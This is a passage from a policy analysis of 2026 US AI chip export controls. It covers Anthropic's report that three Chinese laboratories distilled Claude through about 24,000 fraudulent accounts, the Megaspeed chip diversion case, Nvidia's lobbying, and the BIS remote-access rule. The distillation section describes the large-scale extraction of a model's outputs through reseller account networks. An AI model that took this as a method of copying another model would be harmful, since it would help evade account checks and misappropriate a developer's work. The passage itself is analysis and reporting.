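Anthropic's February 2026 report is more closely connected to chips. In it, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distillation (training a model on another model's answers). According to the report, the laboratories together exchanged more than 16 million messages and answers with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | How Anthropic says it identified the laboratory |
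|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Data attached to the requests led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | The same kind of data matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request data and infrastructure, with timing that fitted the company's product plans |

The accounts averaged roughly 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could also produce. Anthropic therefore had to look for patterns across accounts. It found one network of resellers running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing copying requests with those of ordinary customers. DeepSeek, the best known of the three laboratories, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges.

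OpenAI had made a similar complaint earlier that month in a memo to the House select committee on China. It wrote that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had used intermediaries to hide where their requests came from. Anthropic instead published a summary of its evidence and said it was giving technical details to other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities.

Neither report can have prompted the main vote in Congress on this subject, because the House passed its remote access bill, the Remote Access Security Act, in mid-January (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). The bill had still not become law in November.

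### Whether copying strengthens the case for chip controls

Anthropic argued that much of the progress of Chinese laboratories came from copying American models, so it doesn't show what the laboratories could do alone. This was a reply to people who sometimes cite that progress as proof that chip controls have failed. Anthropic also argued that copying models through large-scale distillation takes advanced chips, so restricting chips limits copying as well as ordinary training.

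The first part of Anthropic's argument is sound but incomplete. If laboratories built a strong model partly by copying another model's answers, their success is poor evidence that chip export controls made no difference. But Anthropic would need to show how much the copying contributed, and a count of exchanges doesn't measure that. The laboratories may have used some of the answers to compare models, or thrown them away.

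A rough calculation raises doubts about the second part. Suppose each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. That makes 32 billion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per token for each of the model's parameters (its learned numbers). For a model that uses 30 billion parameters at a time:

6 × 30 billion × 32 billion ≈ 5.8 × 10^21 operations

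An Nvidia H100 chip working at 40% of peak speed does about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so one pass through the data would take about 4,000 chip-hours. A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the US state laws on frontier AI, would take about 69 million chip-hours. On these assumptions, building a frontier model from scratch takes thousands of times more computing than learning from the copied answers.

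Chips still matter for copying a model. A laboratory needs a capable base model before the answers it collects from another company's model are much use, and it needs more chips to strengthen the copied skills through reinforcement learning and then to serve customers. Chip controls limit all of this. But they barely limit the collection of answers, since a laboratory in Shanghai can open accounts through a reseller and query Claude on American chips. Account checks and limits on unusual traffic are better suited to preventing that collection.

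The same evidence can also support the opposite conclusion about chips. If a laboratory can copy most of a frontier model's ability with little computing power, chip controls delay it less. Supporters of the controls can answer that a copier has to wait for each new American model and then copy it again. The two sides disagree about how far a copied model lags behind the original, which neither company measured in its report.

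Attribution is hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic holds the logs and did not name the industry partners that it said had seen the same behaviour. Linking an account to a laboratory's employee doesn't prove that the laboratory was training on Claude's answers, since the employee might use Claude for ordinary programming. Officials could ask for a sample of the raw logs and compare it with payment records from a reseller or cloud provider, but no official is publicly known to have done so.

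Anthropic also gains if the government limits its rivals' chips, much as Amazon could gain from restrictions on Anthropic. MiniMax and Moonshot sell cheaper models that compete with Claude. Anthropic had supported chip controls long before February, so the findings didn't create its position, but that position gave it a reason to publicise them.

### Megaspeed and the chips in Malaysia

Evidence of chip diversion fits export law much better, because it concerns a controlled item, a buyer and a destination. The largest recent case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres in Southeast Asia. It split off from 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company, in 2023. By October 2025 it had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia's products, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia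 AI*.

Officials suspected that Megaspeed had either shipped chips on to China, which would have broken the rules, or kept them in Malaysia and Indonesia and let Chinese customers use them over the internet, which was not clearly illegal.

The government seems to have found the problem itself. In a joint statement in November 2026, the Commerce and Justice departments said Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring turned up suspicious activity. In September 2024 a BIS official visited Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia and found Nvidia equipment still in its boxes, according to an Arabic summary of the Times's reporting, *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*. Officials worried that Megaspeed would ship the equipment elsewhere after the inspectors left. They suspected some chips had already gone to China, but had no conclusive proof. They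 passed their concerns to Nvidia and to the governments of Singapore and Malaysia.

Companies supplied evidence later, mostly because somebody asked for it:

- In May 2025 Commerce requested Nvidia's records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list the next month.
- In June 2025 BIS agents and Singapore police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, its chief executive at the time. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.
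- Reporters used shipping records from ImportGenius, a trade data company. According to Znews' *Người phụ nữ bí ẩn đang gây rắc rối cho Nvidia*, these showed that most of the chips came through the American branch of a Chinese firm that the US had penalised for supplying China's military.

Trade records like these are easier to check than Anthropic's logs because several parties to a shipment keep their own copies. But trade records cover only the shipment, so investigators need the data centre's customer records to find out who uses a chip once it is installed.

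Nvidia reached the opposite conclusion. Its spokesman said staff had visited Megaspeed's sites and found no sign of chips going to China. He also said Megaspeed's owner was based outside China and had no Chinese shareholders, and that Megaspeed ran a small commercial cloud business. Megaspeed said in December 2025 that there was no evidence of illegal exports, and it has since hired a US law firm to count its chips, according to The Korea Times' *Megaspeed, firm central to Jensen Huang's scandal, pledges to cooperate* (2026).

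A site visit is decent evidence against smuggling if the visitors match serial numbers to sales records, and Nvidia knew its products better than any inspector. It's poor evidence about chips that arrive or leave afterwards. It also doesn't resolve the suspicion about remote customers, since a data centre can keep every chip in place and still sell the computing power to a Chinese company.

The Times reported that a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips, directly or through other companies, for eight months after the "no sell" date, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia replied that the Commerce Department had given it permission to ship. If so, the department was approving deliveries to a group it was already investigating, and it would be hard to blame Nvidia alone. Published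 accounts of the joint statement don't mention any permission.

Commerce finally restricted Megaspeed on 23 November 2026, when it added Megaspeed and six other companies, including Speedmatrix, to the Entity List, a public list of foreign companies and others that need a licence to receive American items. BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not claim that any had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out.

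Commerce restricted Anthropic within about a day of Amazon's call, but restricted Megaspeed only 26 months after inspecting its boxes. Lack of proof can't fully explain the delay, because officials still claimed only a risk when they acted. They may have wanted to protect the criminal investigation, although Megaspeed had known since June 2025 that officials were interested in it.

Other officials blamed the Commerce Department for the delay. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said other agencies had wanted Megaspeed on the trade blacklist "for months, but Commerce has the pen" (CBS News, *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal*). In October 2025, Senator Tom Cotton had asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to investigate the company. Senator Maria Cantwell wrote in November 2026 that the department had delayed despite repeated national security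 warnings since the previous autumn, according to Freedom Bunker's *Megablacklisted* (2026).

### What chip makers argue, and their access to the president

Nvidia's public argument is more about the market than any one customer. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, said in May 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, and called the controls a failure. On this view, a Chinese company that can't buy American chips buys Huawei's, which helps Huawei improve and draws programmers away from Nvidia's software.

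The objection about market share is serious, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone smuggled chips. But market share only measures who makes the sales. The controls were meant to limit China's computing power, and China could buy more of its chips at home and still have far less of it than it would with Nvidia's chips. Nvidia also has an obvious interest in selling more chips, so its claims deserve the same scrutiny as Anthropic's.

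In 2025 Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden chips in fake pregnancy bumps and packed them alongside live lobsters, and Nvidia dismissed these claims as "tall tales". Customs officers had reported cases of both kinds. But a few unusual seizures don't show how many AI chips reach China, and Nvidia was right that large server systems are hard to hide.

Huang also lobbied President Trump in person. In January 2026 he won approval to sell China the H200, a chip more powerful than those China could previously buy. That month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that applications for such chips would be refused with case-by-case review. The conditions included checks against unauthorised remote access. Anthropic had published its report on Chinese spying two months earlier, but this did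 not prevent the change.

Huang's lobbying and Trump's decision are both documented, but it's harder to say how much the lobbying influenced the decision. Trump had his own reasons for favouring sales. When BIS tightened the rules in November, he defended exports of less advanced chips, saying "Selling the other chips is a good thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

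The Megaspeed affair made Huang's lobbying look worse. He resigned in November 2026 after revelations about his relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), whom US intelligence officials reportedly suspected of working for China. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) said that NPR had not verified the suspicion and that nobody knew whether she had influenced his lobbying. China denied the claim, and the attorney general said the Justice Department had not confirmed it. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang at Trump's urging less than two weeks after he resigned.

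### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's interim rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November, the day it was published. It aims to stop companies from certain countries from renting large amounts of computing power abroad. These countries are Macau and those in Country Group D:5, which are under a US arms embargo and include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company counts as coming from one of them if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there.

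| Situation | Who needs a licence | Size limit |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips are going to a foreign data centre, and the supplier knows it will serve such companies | The supplier | More than 12 million aggregate TPP |
| A foreign data centre begins serving them later | Its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the change | The same |
| A data centre was already serving them before 19 November | The data centre, within 90 days | "Significant" computing power, apparently the same amount |
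| Advanced chips are going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | The supplier, whatever the use | None |

Total processing performance (TPP) is BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. It is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works on. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit values:

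989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP

Aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips, so the threshold works out at:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100 chips

The limit is about 95 servers with eight chips each. TechCrunch's figure of about 750 chips, cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), comes from the same calculation with rounder numbers. For the newer B200, which has a TPP of around 36,000, the limit is about 333 chips. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low" and says the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed more than twice as much without a licence.

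Megaspeed's purchases were far above the limit. If a chip and its share of a server cost $40,000, $2 billion would buy 50,000 chips, about 66 times the limit.

The threshold restricts large training runs much more than copying. On the assumptions used earlier, a Chinese laboratory renting 758 H100s would need about ten years for a training run of 10^26 operations, but it could train on 16 million copied exchanges in a little over five hours. BIS did not try to regulate the accounts through which a laboratory collects a model's answers, so the rule does little about the activity that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in February.

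BIS counts the computing power that such companies use at one data centre, or at several "linked" ones that share work as a single system. A Chinese company might therefore try to spread its work among unconnected data centres and stay below the limit at each. This would work better for many small jobs than for one large training run, because the chips in a training run must constantly exchange data.

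If a data centre operator won't or can't say enough about its customers, BIS presumes the supplier knows that the chips need a licence, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead. The operator has to find out who owns its customers, directly or indirectly. Anyone who supplies rivals or rents from them may therefore hold useful evidence. BIS also gave itself the power to send is-informed letters about particular shipments, and a company's tip could support one.

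In the five added countries, which include Malaysia, even a single H100 server for a university may need a licence. BIS says these countries carry a higher risk of diversion. It exempts buyers with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent if the supplier files monthly reports. The exemption does not cover the separate control on data centres, so an American cloud company in Malaysia still needs a licence if it rents more than the threshold to Chinese customers.

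Data centres that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027, counting 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence or face "future export restrictions". BIS will decide applications case by case, but Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that the agency hasn't explained what it will consider, or what happens to a data centre that applies on time and hears nothing. Data centres don't need a licence under this control if they provide the computing power only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, and the supplier reports the arrangement.

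BIS also claims that some of these arrangements had been illegal since 2023, because chips exported mainly for a Chinese company's remote use were exported "for" that company. It wants companies that broke the earlier requirement to report themselves. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) ridicules the claim, saying it surprised much of the industry, which had understood that renting was allowed. A data centre operator that discloses past business now risks a penalty for something it may have thought was legal, so some operators may not report themselves.

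The legal basis is uncertain for the same reason as in June: BIS had long treated remote access as outside its authority. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. This time BIS controls the chips themselves, and treats a data centre's change to a forbidden use as a transfer of the hardware. That is a firmer basis than Lutnick had for Fable, because chips are plainly subject to export law, but WilmerHale still doubts that BIS has authority for all of it.

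### Where the rule came from

The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that agencies had disagreed about whether to issue the rule. Bessent's complaint about Megaspeed also suggests such a disagreement.

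The New York Times reported that Lutnick had tried to weaken the limits on chips for China, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. The New York Times also reported that a Malaysian data centre due to open in 2027 would supply a Chinese technology company. The data centre's operator is a client of Cantor Fitzgerald, a financial firm that Lutnick once led and his sons now run. This is a potential conflict of interest, but it doesn't prove that Lutnick acted on it. In their joint statement, the Commerce and Justice departments credited Commerce, which Lutnick heads, with the Megaspeed investigation.

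Representative Michael Lawler had introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025, before the scandal, arguing that controls on physical exports still let Chinese companies reach American technology through the cloud, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported before the release that the Commerce Department was finishing its remote access rule and that the rule could help answer criticism of the department.

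BIS released the rule within a week of Huang's resignation. The scandal may have made further delay embarrassing, but no published document shows that it changed the rule's timing or contents. Megaspeed's reported business closely matches what BIS restricted, and the companies listed with it on the Entity List are in three of the five added countries. But many other data centres in the region also rented chips to Chinese customers, and BIS does not name Megaspeed in its opening explanation of the rule.

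It doesn't cite any AI company's report there either. BIS lists cyber-espionage and "algorithmic theft" among the things an adversary could do with advanced AI, which may recall Anthropic's two reports. But BIS describes theft carried out with AI's help, whereas Anthropic had complained of laboratories copying an AI model. Officials had read many other warnings about Chinese spying by then, so wording this general can't be traced to Anthropic.
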